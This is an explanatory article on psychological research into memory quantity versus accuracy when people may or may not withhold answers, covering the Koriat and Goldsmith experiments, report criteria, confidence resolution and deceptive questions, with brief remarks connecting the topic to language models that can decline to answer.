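# Memory accuracy and quantity in free and forced report, in people and in language models

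## What is the difference between remembering a lot and reporting accurately?

Psychologists score what people report from memory in two ways. Quantity is the share of everything asked about, or everything studied, that a person gets right. Accuracy is the share of the answers actually given that are right. The two can differ when people are free to leave things out, as they usually are outside an exam. A witness can say "I don't remember", and a friend telling a story skips the parts he has forgotten. Research since the early 1990s, much of it by Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith at the University of Haifa in Israel, has examined how people use this freedom and what they lose by it. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they can also decline to answer.

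Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe a witness to an event at which five people were present. She names three of them, all correctly, so her quantity is 60% (three of five people) and her accuracy is 100% (three of three names). If she then adds a fourth, incorrect name, her accuracy drops to 75% and her quantity stays at 60%. Leaving people out lowers her quantity score but not her accuracy score, which depends only on the names she gives.

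Suppose a test has N questions, and a person answers R of them and gets C right. Quantity is C/N and accuracy is C/R. Coverage is the share of questions answered, R/N, so quantity equals accuracy times coverage. A forced-report test requires people to answer every question, even if they have to guess, so R equals N and the two scores are the same. Someone who gets 12 of 20 forced choices right scores 60% on both, and whether to call that score quantity or accuracy depends only on what the tester wanted to know.

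In a free-report test people may withhold answers, so R can be smaller than N. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, give the example of someone who studies 25 words and reports 12, of which 10 are right. That is 40% quantity and 83% accuracy. Withholding a wrong answer raises accuracy and costs nothing, while withholding a right one lowers quantity, so the result depends on which answers a person keeps back. (Benchmarks for language models usually print the quantity score under the name "accuracy", which makes the two literatures easy to misread side by side.)

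### A store and an account

*Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) links the two scores to two views of what memory is. The older view is that memory is a storehouse. John Locke used the word in 1690, and the laboratory tradition that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus in the nineteenth century worked as if memory literally were one. Experimenters gave people a list of words, waited, and counted how many they could recall. Each correct word counted equally, and in most studies of free recall the experimenters ignored any wrong words that people produced. On this view, forgetting means that items have gone missing from the store.

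The other picture treats a memory as a more or less faithful account of a past event. Koriat and Goldsmith call this the correspondence view and trace it to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who argued in 1932 that people rebuild the past when they remember it. On this view, forgetting makes the account less faithful to the facts, and it matters which details a person remembers. If a witness remembers the burglar's hat and forgets his gun, she has recalled one item out of two but missed the more important one.

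Percentages capture the correspondence picture of memory rather badly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser studied the testimony of John Dean, the White House lawyer who gave evidence in the Watergate affair, and found that Dean's accounts of particular conversations often matched the real ones poorly, although he was right about the people involved and what they were doing. A count of correct statements would not show this. Koriat and Goldsmith acknowledged the problem but still marked reports item by item because that let them measure both quantity and accuracy with the same test. The reply *Correspondence conception of memory* (1996) judged their distinction largely valid but the correspondence picture conceptually vulnerable and inapplicable to much of the actual research. That may be so, but one can calculate what share of a witness's statements are true without any theory of what memory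 is.

### The recall-recognition puzzle

The research started from a disagreement about which kind of test to trust. In a recall test people produce the answer themselves, and in a recognition test they choose it from alternatives. Decades of laboratory work with word lists had found recognition better, but specialists in eyewitness testimony held nearly the opposite view. They advised letting witnesses tell the story freely before asking them specific questions, and still trusting the free account more than the answers.

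In 1977 Lipton showed people a film of a murder and questioned them in different ways. Accuracy was highest for free narrative, followed by open-ended questions, leading questions and multiple choice. Neisser tested memory for events in a seminar he had taught and found hardly any errors in recall but many in recognition. Some researchers took findings like these as a sign that memory works differently in real life than in the laboratory.

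Koriat and Goldsmith (1994), in *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts*, called the conflict the recall-recognition paradox. Part of it goes away at once, because the laboratory researchers had measured quantity and the eyewitness researchers accuracy. In Lipton's own data the quantity scores ran the other way, lowest for free narrative and highest for multiple choice, and Neisser's students recalled very little. But it remains odd that producing an answer should make it more trustworthy than choosing it. Here Koriat and Goldsmith noticed a flaw common to the comparisons. Recall tests nearly always let people leave a blank, and recognition tests nearly always demand a choice for every item. Researchers had been varying two things at once, the format of the test and the option to withhold, and crediting the whole effect to format. (Free recall also lets people answer vaguely, a choice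 of what psychologists call grain size.)

### The 1994 experiments

To fix this, the experimenters ran the two combinations that hardly anyone used, recall in which people had to answer every question and recognition in which they could skip questions. Eighty-nine psychology students took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who composed the "Moonlight" Sonata. Every correct answer was a single word or a name, so nobody could gain by being vague. Some students wrote their answers on a blank line and others chose among five alternatives. They earned one shekel, about 50 US cents, for a right answer and lost the same amount for a wrong one. Students who were allowed to skip neither earned nor lost money when they did. The experimenters calculated the payment from 15 randomly chosen questions and did not collect money from students who had a net loss.

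| Test | Quantity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 47.8 | 76.6 |
| Forced recall | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Free recognition | 61.5 | 76.9 |
| Forced recognition | 67.0 | 67.0 |

Earlier researchers had compared free recall with forced recognition, and these two tests showed the expected paradox, with recall more accurate but recognition producing more correct answers. When both groups could skip questions, their accuracy was practically identical, so recall's advantage in accuracy came from the freedom to withhold answers. Recognition produced more correct answers than recall whether or not people could skip. Free recognition is therefore arguably the best of the four tests, because it matches free recall in accuracy and produces more correct answers.

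Afterwards the experimenters made the free-report students answer the questions they had skipped, about 23 each in recall and 12 in recognition. Only 14% of these answers were right in recall and 31% in recognition, where blind guessing would give 20%. The students had been holding back their worse answers, along with some correct ones.

Averaged over the two formats, the option to withhold raised accuracy by 19 points and lowered quantity by 3, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. In recall, accuracy rose by 29 points with no loss of quantity, while in recognition it rose by 10 points and quantity fell by between 5 and 6. These figures compare different groups of students. Within the free-report groups, each person withheld about three right answers in recall and four in recognition, or roughly 5 and 7 points of quantity out of 60 questions, so withholding did reduce quantity, though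 probably only slightly. Testing the same people with and without the option gives a cleaner measure. *The effects of distraction on metacognition and metacognition on distraction*, a later study of recognition memory, did this and subtracted each participant's forced-report score from their free-report accuracy to find the gain from saying "don't know".

A second experiment used a word list, the kind of material typical of the storehouse tradition. Sixty people heard 35 common Hebrew words and, after about four minutes of other tasks, tried to recall them or to pick each one out of a row of five. Accuracy was 83% for free recall and 85% for free recognition, against 66% for forced recognition. Quantity was 28% for free recall and more than 60% for both kinds of recognition. The pattern that had seemed peculiar to real life therefore also appeared with a list of unrelated words. This fits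 an objection Winograd later raised in *Contexts and functions of retrieval* (1996). He accepted much of Koriat and Goldsmith's analysis but denied any essential break between laboratory and everyday research, arguing that an ordinary laboratory experiment already motivates people to be accurate. The word-list experiment supports him only partly, because its instructions added an incentive for accuracy by deducting a point for every error.

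The third experiment penalized errors more heavily. Fifty-six students took the general-knowledge test with the option to skip questions. They earned one shekel for each right answer but lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong one. Accuracy rose to 90% in recall and 93% in recognition. Fourteen students, a quarter of the group, made no errors while giving between 12 and 38 answers. Compared with the first experiment's free-report groups, accuracy was 15 points higher and quantity was 13 points lower, whereas the earlier 19-point gain in accuracy had come with almost no loss of quantity.

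The extra accuracy came from stricter screening. The two sets of free-report groups knew the answers to similar shares of the questions, 61.9% and 61.0%, counting answers that students first withheld and later supplied. But under the harsh terms, students withheld more wrong answers and many more right ones. They withheld nearly 9 right answers per person in recall and 15 in recognition, compared with 3 and 4 before. Money has much less effect on quantity. Earlier experimenters who paid people for every correct answer, or pressed them to produce more words, got few additional correct answers and many errors.

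It is less certain how far this applies to police interviews. A quiz presents alternatives neutrally, but an interrogator may press a plausible wrong one on a witness, a difference Koriat and Goldsmith credit Neisser with pointing out. They also note that direct questions can still contaminate what a witness says later. The advice to begin with free narrative still holds, although the experiments cast doubt on the usual reason for it. They also suggest that an interviewer who has to ask direct questions should make "I don't know" an acceptable reply.

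More recent evidence shows that recall of real events can be very accurate. In *The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020), younger and older adults described experiences whose details the researchers could check. The experiences were a mask-fitting procedure for hospital staff and an audio-guided art tour. After delays of two days to two years, 93–95% of the checkable details that people volunteered were correct. Accuracy stayed high with greater age and longer delays, but people recalled fewer details. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they recalled at best about 25% of the experience. Diamond reports in TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?* that memory scientists and other academics, given a description of the study, had predicted that more than half of what people recalled would be wrong. He adds that the study involved no misinformation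 or leading questions. It also had no forced-report group, so it can't show how much of the accuracy came from people leaving out details they were unsure of.

### Monitoring and control

Screening out one's own errors requires monitoring and control. Monitoring is judging how likely a candidate answer is to be correct, and control is using that judgment to decide whether to report the answer and how precisely. Koriat and Goldsmith based their model of the decision to report on these two processes, which are distinct from having a good memory. They describe a witness who remembers very little of a distant event but can tell perfectly which of her recollections are correct. She does badly when she has to answer every question. When she is allowed to skip questions, she gives only the few details she is sure of, and all of them are true.

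Monitoring can have good calibration but poor resolution, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers a person gives with 70% confidence should be right. Resolution is how well confidence separates the person's right answers from the wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall. The 1994 experiments included no confidence ratings, so they don't measure calibration, but they give indirect evidence of resolution because the volunteered answers were right much more often than the withheld ones.

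Calibration and resolution are easy to confuse. Suppose someone gives 20 answers, each with 50% confidence, and gets 10 right. Their calibration is perfect because their confidence matches their accuracy, but they have no resolution because they are equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Being free to withhold answers therefore doesn't help them. They will either report all 20, with 50% accuracy, or report none, depending on whether 50% confidence is enough for them to answer.

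Now suppose that the same person gives 41% confidence to each of the 10 right answers and 40% to each of the 10 wrong ones. Calibration is very poor, since all the answers at 41% are right and all those at 40% are wrong. Yet resolution is perfect, and a person who reported only the answers at 41% would give all 10 right answers and no wrong ones, for 100% accuracy with no loss of quantity. However, the person may not know where to set the cutoff, and would report nothing if they set it at 50%.

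## How do people decide whether to answer or say "I don't know"?

Koriat and Goldsmith's 1996 model describes what happens between remembering something and saying it. The model is simple enough that a little algebra shows what people gain and lose by withholding an answer. Koriat and Goldsmith then tested it on 71 students.

### From question to report

One of the questions in the experiment was "What was the name of the first emperor of Rome?" A student searches her memory and finds a best candidate, say Augustus. She judges how likely it is to be right, perhaps 70%, and compares this estimate with her report criterion, the minimum confidence she requires to report an answer. She writes "Augustus" if her criterion is 60%, but leaves the line blank if it is 80%. If nothing plausible comes to mind, her best candidate is a wild guess with a probability of zero, and she withholds it under any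 criterion above zero.

A person who can say "I don't know" has only their confidence to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Withholding a wrong answer protects their accuracy without lowering quantity, but withholding a right one lowers quantity, and lowers accuracy too unless everything else they report is correct.

The model does not describe how people search their memory or where their confidence comes from, so it applies equally to recall and recognition. It also assumes that people cannot retrieve more correct answers just because they want to, and can improve a report only by screening it. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Reporting*, list four things that determine how well someone does in free report: how many right answers she can retrieve, how well her confidence separates them from the wrong ones, how closely her decisions follow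 her confidence (control sensitivity), and where she sets the criterion. Earlier researchers, who had borrowed the idea of a criterion from signal-detection theory, mostly considered only the number of right answers and the criterion.

### Choosing a criterion

The best criterion depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. Suppose a right answer earns G, a wrong one costs L, and silence earns and costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting it brings in pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero, and so better than silence, when

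p > L / (G + L).

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, the criterion is .50. If a wrong answer loses ten times as much, the criterion is 10/11, or about .91. Koriat and Goldsmith used both payoffs in their experiment.

The same rule works for other ways of scoring a test. Koriat and Goldsmith (1998), in *The Role of Metacognitive Processes in the Regulation of Memory Performance*, discuss the formula scoring that examiners often apply to multiple-choice tests. With five alternatives, a student gains one point for a right answer and loses a quarter of a point for a wrong one. The criterion is .25/1.25, or .20, which equals the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who guesses blindly therefore neither gains nor loses on average, and one who can rule out a single alternative should guess.

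In the harshest of the 1994 experiments, students lost all their winnings if they gave one wrong answer, so each answer put more money at risk than the one before. A student who has given n answers can expect to win n shekels times the chance that all of them are right. If she adds an answer that has probability p of being right, independently of the others, she can expect n + 1 shekels times p times the chance that the first n are right. She should therefore add it only when p exceeds n/(n + 1), which is about .95 after 20 answers.

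Outside an exam, people usually have to guess at G and L. A detective looking for leads may want everything a witness can offer, since a false lead wastes only some time, whereas one false statement at a trial can do great harm. The same witness should therefore set a lower criterion for the detective than for the court. People also add penalties of their own. Koriat and Goldsmith describe finding correct answers that students had crossed out on course exams, even though there was no penalty for errors. They suggest that the students wanted to be accurate or to avoid looking foolish. If so, L was above zero for these students, although the exam set it at zero.

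The rule also assumes that p is accurate. Koriat and Goldsmith describe a test-taker who decides to report any answer with a better than 25% chance of being correct. If she is overconfident, some of the answers she rates at 30% really have a 15% chance, and she takes more risks than she intended. An underconfident person with the same criterion withholds answers she would have wanted to report. Poor calibration can therefore make a sensible criterion work badly even when resolution is good.

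### What accuracy costs in quantity

How much quantity a person gives up for accuracy depends on how her confidence is distributed. Suppose her confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that half of all her candidate answers are right. With a criterion of c she reports the answers whose confidence lies between c and 1. Her coverage is 1 − c. The confidence of these answers averages (1 + c)/2, halfway between c and 1, and because she is perfectly calibrated this is also her accuracy. Quantity is accuracy times coverage:

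(1 + c)/2 × (1 − c) = (1 − c²)/2.

| Criterion c | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) | Quantity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced report) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| .5 | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |
| .9 | 10 | 95 | 9.5 |

Raising the criterion from 0 to .5 raises accuracy by 25 points and lowers quantity by 12.5 points. Raising it further to .9 raises accuracy by only 20 more points and lowers quantity by another 28 points.

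Later gains in accuracy reduce quantity more because the person has to drop answers that are more likely to be correct. When she raises her criterion slightly from .1, about 10% of the answers she drops are correct, compared with about 90% when she raises it slightly from .9. At a criterion of c, each further point of accuracy lowers quantity by 2c points, which is 0.2 points at .1, one point at .5 and 1.8 points at .9.

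Whether this person should withhold answers depends on how many points she gains for a correct answer and loses for an error. On a test of 60 questions with equal gains and losses, she would average zero points if she answered everything and 15 points if she used a criterion of .5. If errors lost her ten times as many points and she kept the criterion at .5, she would lose more than 50 points. She would do best by raising it to .91, which would lead her to answer five or six questions and score about 3 points.

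Koriat and Goldsmith's own simulation uses 11 levels of confidence (0, .1, .2 and so on up to 1), with an equal share of the answers at each. Accuracy is the same as in the table, but quantity falls less steeply. With a criterion of .9, the person still reports the answers at .9 and 1, which are two elevenths of the total, so her quantity is about 17% rather than 9.5%. The pattern is the same, and it also held when they varied the overall share of right answers.

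Koriat and Goldsmith point out that this curve fits the 1994 results. The freedom to skip questions had made students much more accurate with little loss of quantity, and the threat of losing everything had then raised accuracy further but with a far greater loss. They also cite an experiment by Barnes and colleagues in which a right answer earned either eight times or twice as much as a wrong one lost. Under the payoff rule, the criteria should be only .11 and .33, low enough that withholding would reduce quantity little. In the worked example above, those criteria reduce quantity by less than 1 point and by 5 to 6 points, respectively. Barnes and colleagues found significantly fewer errors than with no penalty, and no significant loss of quantity.

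If the person's confidence had perfect resolution, she would not have to trade quantity for accuracy. If she gives a confidence of 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, any criterion above zero removes all the errors and keeps all the right answers. Her accuracy rises from 50% to 100% and her quantity stays at 50%. The same report is best under all payoffs, so she doesn't need to know them.

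At the other extreme, a person's confidence may have nothing to do with whether she is right. Half of her answers are then correct at every confidence level, so her accuracy stays at 50% wherever she sets the criterion. If her confidence is still spread evenly from 0 to 1, a criterion of .5 makes her withhold half of her answers, and her quantity drops from 50% to 25%. She would do better to answer everything, unless the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the reward for a right one, in which case she should withhold every answer. She may not realize this, because her confidence can feel as informative to her as other people's does to them.

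Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. In further simulations, Koriat and Goldsmith gradually moved confidence from the middle of the scale toward its two ends while keeping it perfectly calibrated. The more answers had confidence near 0 or 1, the less quantity the person lost for a given accuracy. So two people who are equally well calibrated and know equally many answers can lose very different amounts of quantity to reach the same accuracy.

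### The experiment with two tests

To test whether people use a criterion in this way, we need to know the answers they hold back as well as those they give. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore gave each student the same test twice, using the 60 general-knowledge questions from 1994. For each question, 36 students wrote their own answer (recall) and 35 chose among five alternatives (recognition). The first time, the students had to answer every question and rate how likely each answer was to be right. The scale ran from 0 to 100% for recall and from 20% to 100% for recognition, where a blind guess has a 20% chance of being right. Koriat and Goldsmith offered no money for this part.

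Immediately afterwards, the students took the test again and could skip questions. About half of them gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, the same moderate payoffs as in the first 1994 experiment. The others gained one shekel for a right answer but lost ten for a wrong one, and every answer they gave counted. As before, nobody had to pay a net loss.

| Test | Forced report: correct (%) | Free report, 1:1: accuracy (%) | Free report, 1:1: quantity (%) | Free report, 1:10: accuracy (%) | Free report, 1:10: quantity (%) |
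|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7 | 76.4 | 38.0 | 88.1 | 38.5 |
| Recognition | 63.5 | 84.4 | 47.3 | 91.1 | 43.6 |

In the recall test, students who gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one reached 76.4% accuracy when they could skip questions, compared with 46.7% when they had to answer every question. Their quantity, the share of all questions they answered correctly, was 38.0% when they could skip. The option to skip reduced quantity by a statistically reliable amount in both recall and recognition, whereas in 1994 it had barely reduced quantity.

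The tenfold penalty raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points and lowered quantity by between 5 and 6, after a statistical adjustment for how much the students knew. Averaged over recall and recognition, adjusted accuracy was 88.7% with the high penalty and 81.4% with the moderate one, while adjusted quantity was 39.1% and 44.6%. The adjustment was needed because the students in the high-penalty groups happened to know more. They had got 57.3% right in forced report, before the payoffs applied to anyone, against 52.5% for the others. Without the adjustment, the high penalty appears to have raised accuracy in recall by 12 points with no loss of quantity.

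In their 2008 chapter, Goldsmith and Koriat give the adjusted figures separately for recall and recognition. In recall, the option to skip questions raised accuracy about 31 points above the forced-report score and lowered quantity by about 6 points. The high penalty then raised accuracy by about 10 more points and lowered quantity by about 4 more. The quantity lost per point of accuracy gained therefore roughly doubled, from about 0.2 to 0.4 points. It also roughly doubled in recognition, from about 0.7 to 1.4 points. One would expect this increase from the simulations, but the experiment can't trace the shape of the whole curve because it used only two payoffs.

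Improving accuracy reduced quantity more in recognition than in recall, but part of that reduction was probably the loss of lucky guesses. With the moderate penalty, students skipped about 26 of the 60 multiple-choice questions. Blind guessing on those questions would have produced about 5 right answers, or 9 percentage points of the quantity score. Quantity fell by about 14 points from forced to free report, so lucky guesses in forced report could account for more than half of the drop.

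### Did confidence decide what students reported?

The students judged their own answers well. In recall they were right 47% of the time and their confidence averaged 50%, and in recognition they were right 64% of the time and their confidence averaged 67%. Koriat and Goldsmith measured resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mainly with the gamma correlation. Gamma is 1 when all of a person's right answers have higher confidence than their wrong ones, and 0 when confidence doesn't separate them. It averaged .87 for recall and .68 for recognition. This means that when a student gave different confidence to a right and a wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 93% of the time in recall and 84% in recognition.

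Recall students put 58% of their confidence ratings at the very top or bottom of the scale, compared with 46% for recognition students. When no answer comes to mind in recall, people can be almost certain that a guess will be wrong, but when they choose among five options, even their worst guess has a fair chance of being right. This helps to explain why recall students gave up less quantity to gain accuracy, since confidence near the ends of the scale flattened the tradeoff between quantity and accuracy in the simulations.

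The students' confidence in an answer predicted whether they would report it even better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The gamma correlation between confidence and reporting was .97 for recall and .93 for recognition. Reported answers had an average confidence of 89%, and withheld answers 29%. The students therefore relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, though they probably had nothing better to rely on.

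To estimate each student's criterion, the experimenters tried every confidence level the student had used. For each level, they counted how many of the student's decisions fitted the rule "report everything at or above this level and withhold the rest", and they chose the level that fitted the most decisions. On average, this threshold matched 92% of a student's decisions, while a rule of never answering would have matched about half.

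The 92% is good evidence that students reported the answers they were surer of, but weaker evidence of exactly where each student's threshold lay. Many ratings were close to 0 or 100%, so quite different thresholds would often fit a student's decisions almost equally well. When several thresholds tied for the best fit, the experimenters used the highest, so their estimates are upper bounds.

The estimated criterion averaged .61 with the moderate penalty and .84 with the high one. Students facing the high penalty gave fewer answers (26.9 against 30.9) and were more confident in those they gave (93% against 84%). So they responded to the payoffs, but the payoff rule requires criteria of .50 and .91. Recall students averaged .50 and .80 and recognition students .71 and .88, so only the recall students with the moderate penalty, where gains and losses were equal, matched the rule.

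Being too lenient was expensive when errors cost ten shekels. Students in that group who took the recall test averaged roughly 23 right answers and three wrong ones, a net loss. But the experimenters had promised not to collect losses, so a student who suspected she was already below zero had no financial reason to be careful with the next answer. The averages don't show how many students misjudged the risk and how many took a sensible gamble.

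Koriat and Goldsmith wrote in 1996 that students were relatively effective at choosing a criterion that would maximize their payoff. Figures in their 2008 chapter suggest that some of those students were less effective. For that chapter, they went back to the recall data and picked out the eight students with the best resolution and the eight with the worst. They then used each student's own ratings and answers to work out which criterion would have earned the most.

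| Students and penalty | Best criterion | Estimated criterion | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best resolution, 1:1 | .48 | .23 | 3 |
| Best resolution, 1:10 | .63 | .77 | 5 |
| Worst resolution, 1:1 | .68 | .39 | 6 |
| Worst resolution, 1:10 | 1.0 | .57 | 29 |

The students with the best resolution lost few points even though their criterion was well off the ideal. They were much more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a misplaced criterion led them to report few wrong answers and withhold few right ones. The students with the worst resolution got about as many questions right in forced report. When the penalty for an error was ten points, they should have reported only answers they were certain of, but they set a much lower criterion and scored 29 points less than they could have. Each row covers only a handful of students, so the exact numbers mean little.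 Still, people who are poor at judging their answers may also fail to see how cautious this should make them.

### What testing people twice can establish

Because the students took the same test twice, the experimenters could separate what the students knew from what they chose to report. Only 1.1% of the answers changed between the two tests, and the changes were as likely to make an answer worse as better, so the students became more accurate by dropping answers.

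The criterion is estimated from the students' own confidence ratings. If something led students to write 60% where they would otherwise have written 70%, without feeling any less sure, their estimated criterion would fall even though they were just as cautious as before. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, accepts this weakness but thinks such changes are unlikely to be common. In this experiment, the students rated their answers before the payoffs came into force, so the penalty could not have affected the ratings. The comparison between .61 and .84 is therefore fairly safe. The finding that recognition students set a higher criterion than recall students is less safe, because the two groups used different confidence scales.

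Koriat and Goldsmith suspect that having to answer every question first makes people more selective when they are later allowed to skip some. In the first 1994 experiment, students who took only the free-report test answered 63% of the questions in recall and 80% in recognition. In 1996, students with the same questions and the same one-shekel gains and losses had already taken the forced test, and they answered only 50% and 55%. Such an effect would also explain why the option to skip questions reduced quantity in 1996 but hardly did so in 1994.

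They could check whether test order affected the criterion in their second experiment, in which 30 students took both tests and half began with free report. The estimated criterion over all the questions they analyzed was .75 for students who began with forced report and .56 for those who began with free report. Most of the difference came from deceptive questions, which people tend to answer wrongly but with confidence. On ordinary questions the criteria were .71 and .65, a difference that could easily be chance. But with only 15 students in each order, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

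Rating every answer just before deciding what to report may also have led students to follow their confidence more consistently than they would in conversation or when testifying in court. Students who began with free report avoided this problem because they decided what to report before they rated anything. But they may then have given low ratings to answers on questions they had skipped, to match their decisions. The main results on ordinary questions were the same in both orders, so it is unlikely that either bias alone produced them.

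Later experiments varied the procedure. In some, Goldsmith and Koriat kept the answers from the forced test and asked people to mark the ones they wanted to count for points. Kelley and Sahakyan had people answer each question, rate their answer and decide whether to report it before moving on to the next. According to Goldsmith and Koriat, the results are quite consistent across these versions.

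None of these arrangements proves that confidence causes the decision to report. When an answer comes to mind quickly and easily, that ease might separately make people feel sure of it and want to report it. But the deceptive questions rule out the possibility that students were sensing which answers were correct, because on those questions they still reported the answers they felt sure of, and only 21% of what they reported was right.

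## What goes wrong when confidence misleads or is ignored?

Koriat and Goldsmith used the deceptive questions in the second of the two experiments they published in 1996. A typical one is "What is the capital of Australia?" Many people confidently answer Sydney, but the capital is Canberra. Others are sure that Mozart or Beethoven composed the "Unfinished" Symphony, which is by Schubert. If people can screen their answers only by how sure they feel, being allowed to skip such questions should hardly help them.

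### An experiment with deceptive questions

Thirty students took a recall test of 90 general-knowledge questions in mixed order: 30 deceptive, 30 ordinary, and 30 so difficult that they seldom brought any answer to mind. Koriat had tried the questions out on other people, and the experimenters used his results to choose ordinary questions that were about as likely as the deceptive ones to bring some answer to mind. As in the first experiment, the students took the test in both forced and free report, but only with the moderate payoffs of one shekel gained or lost per answer.

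The table below includes a third set of questions, which the experimenters put together from 12 ordinary and 18 difficult ones to match the deceptive questions in how few answers the students knew.

| Questions | Forced report: correct (%) | Free report: accuracy (%) | Free report: quantity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9 | 75.0 | 22.3 |
| Deceptive | 11.8 | 21.0 | 7.6 |
| Matched set | 11.2 | 63.0 | 8.6 |

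The students' confidence averaged 31% on the ordinary questions, where they got 28% right, and 32% on the deceptive ones, where they got 12% right. A student who was only overconfident could have made up for it with a higher criterion, but the students' resolution was also much worse on the deceptive questions. The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was .90 on the ordinary questions and .26 on the deceptive ones. Excluding ties, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones about 95% of the time on ordinary questions and 63% on deceptive ones, compared with 50% expected by chance.

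The students nevertheless relied on their confidence almost as much for deceptive questions as for ordinary ones. The correlation between confidence and reporting was .95 on ordinary questions and .88 on deceptive ones, and their estimated criteria were similar (.68 and .63). The answers they reported to deceptive questions had an average confidence of 67%, more than three times their accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith had not expected the correlation to drop at all, and they suggest that confidence in the deceptive answers may have been less stable from one test to the other.

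The option to skip questions raised accuracy by 47 points on the ordinary questions and by 9 on the deceptive ones, while lowering quantity by similar amounts, about 6 and 4 points. Students needed 50% accuracy to break even. The averages imply that a typical student answered about 11 of the 30 deceptive questions, got only two or so right and lost about six shekels. On the ordinary questions, the same student answered about nine, got nearly seven right and gained four or five shekels. Students would have done better to skip every deceptive question, but they couldn't tell which ones were deceptive.

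The deceptive questions were also harder than the ordinary ones, so the experimenters needed the matched set, in which students knew equally few answers. The option to skip still raised accuracy on the matched set to 63%, excluding three students who reported no answers from it. The matched set may have made screening too easy, though, because most of its questions brought nothing to mind and people can readily skip a question when they draw a blank. The original comparison between ordinary and deceptive questions avoids this problem, because the two sets were about equally likely to bring an answer to mind. Neither comparison controls for both students' knowledge and how often an answer came to mind, but a lack of knowledge alone can't explain why free report helped so little on the deceptive questions.

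### Where confidence comes from

In *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, Koriat and Helstrup side with researchers who think that people infer what they know from cues, such as how quickly something comes to mind. They also describe evidence against the theory that people can sense directly how strong a memory is. The cues people use are usually good, so people usually judge their memory fairly well, but when a cue is misleading, they have nothing better to check it against.

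Much of this evidence concerns judgments other than confidence in an answer. In one experiment, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz had people answer questions and then predict whether they would later be able to recall each answer without the question. The faster people had found an answer, the more likely they thought they were to recall it, but they were actually more likely to recall the answers they had found slowly. They should not have made this mistake if they could sense the strength of their memories directly.

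In another experiment, Koriat and three colleagues had people study word pairs and predict how well they would remember them immediately, a day later or a week later. The predictions were the same for all three delays, although people remembered far less after a week. Other people, asked only to estimate how much learners would remember after each delay, were nearly right. So people know that memories fade, but they seem not to use this knowledge when they judge how well they have learned a particular item. They go by how easily they can process it at that moment.

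The clearest evidence that ease of retrieval affects confidence in an answer comes from a 1993 experiment by Kelley and Lindsay. They showed people possible answers to general-knowledge questions before the test. Those answers then came to mind more easily, and people were more confident in them whether they were right or wrong. Someone who already thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia would presumably be even surer after reading the word "Sydney", because she may mistake the effect of recent reading for knowledge.

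The familiarity of a question can have a similar effect. A "feeling of knowing" is the sense that one knows an answer even when it hasn't come to mind. Goldsmith and Koriat cite work by Reder and Ritter, and separate work by Schwartz and Metcalfe, in which showing people the cue in advance increased this feeling but did not help them remember more answers. Chandler found that when people studied one set of pictures and then saw another set that resembled it, they became more confident on a recognition test of the first set but did worse on it.

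People also judge what they know by how much comes to mind. In an experiment Koriat published in 1993, people memorized short strings of letters, later recalled as many letters as they could, and rated how likely they were to recognize the whole string. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they recalled, including wrong ones. In ordinary life, recalling a lot is usually a sign of knowing a lot, because most of what people recall is correct. Deceptive questions are an exception, because most of what they bring to mind supports a wrong answer.

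Koriat later proposed a more general account, the self-consistency model, which he set out in full in 2012. It applies to choices between two answers. A person thinks of several considerations, one after another, each favoring one answer. She chooses the answer that most of them favor, and the more they agree, the more confident she is. People with similar experience draw their considerations from roughly the same pool.

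This can make people who are wrong more confident than people who are right. Suppose that people must choose between Sydney and Canberra, that 70% of the considerations in the pool favor Sydney, and that each person draws five at random. Then 84% of people draw a majority for Sydney, and on average 77% of their considerations support it. The other 16% draw a majority for Canberra, but on average only 64% of their considerations support it. The people who wrongly choose Sydney are therefore more confident than the people who correctly choose Canberra, because their considerations agree more. If 70% of the pool favored the right answer instead, the people who were right would be more confident.

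In Koriat's experiments with general-knowledge questions, people who gave the more popular answer were more confident than people who gave the less popular one, whether or not the popular answer was right. Confidence was therefore a useful guide on questions that most people got right but misleading on questions that most people got wrong. These results are weaker evidence of a cause than the priming experiments, because Koriat compared questions that already differed in how much people agreed on the answer. Popular answers also tend to come to mind faster, so ease of retrieval could explain part of the pattern.

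When wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones, raising the criterion removes the right answers first. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that free report could then make people less accurate than forced report. Their deceptive questions did not cause this, since the correlation between confidence and correctness was still slightly positive.

People can also have too little confidence in correct answers and withhold them. Goldsmith and Koriat describe an experiment by Higham in which people studied words, each paired with a weakly related word. The test cue was either that weakly related word or a strongly related one that they had not studied. In forced report, people produced as many of the studied words with one type of cue as with the other. But with the strong cue, they often didn't recognize the word they produced as one they had studied, so they withheld it in free report. A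 tester who used only free report would have concluded that the strong cues made the words harder to retrieve. When a later experiment used new and studied cues that were equally related to the studied words, the type of cue affected both retrieval and monitoring.

### Children

A group may give inaccurate reports because they remember little, because they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, or because they don't act on the difference (poor control sensitivity). They may also set a lower criterion for answering than others do. Testing people in both forced and free report helps tell these problems apart.

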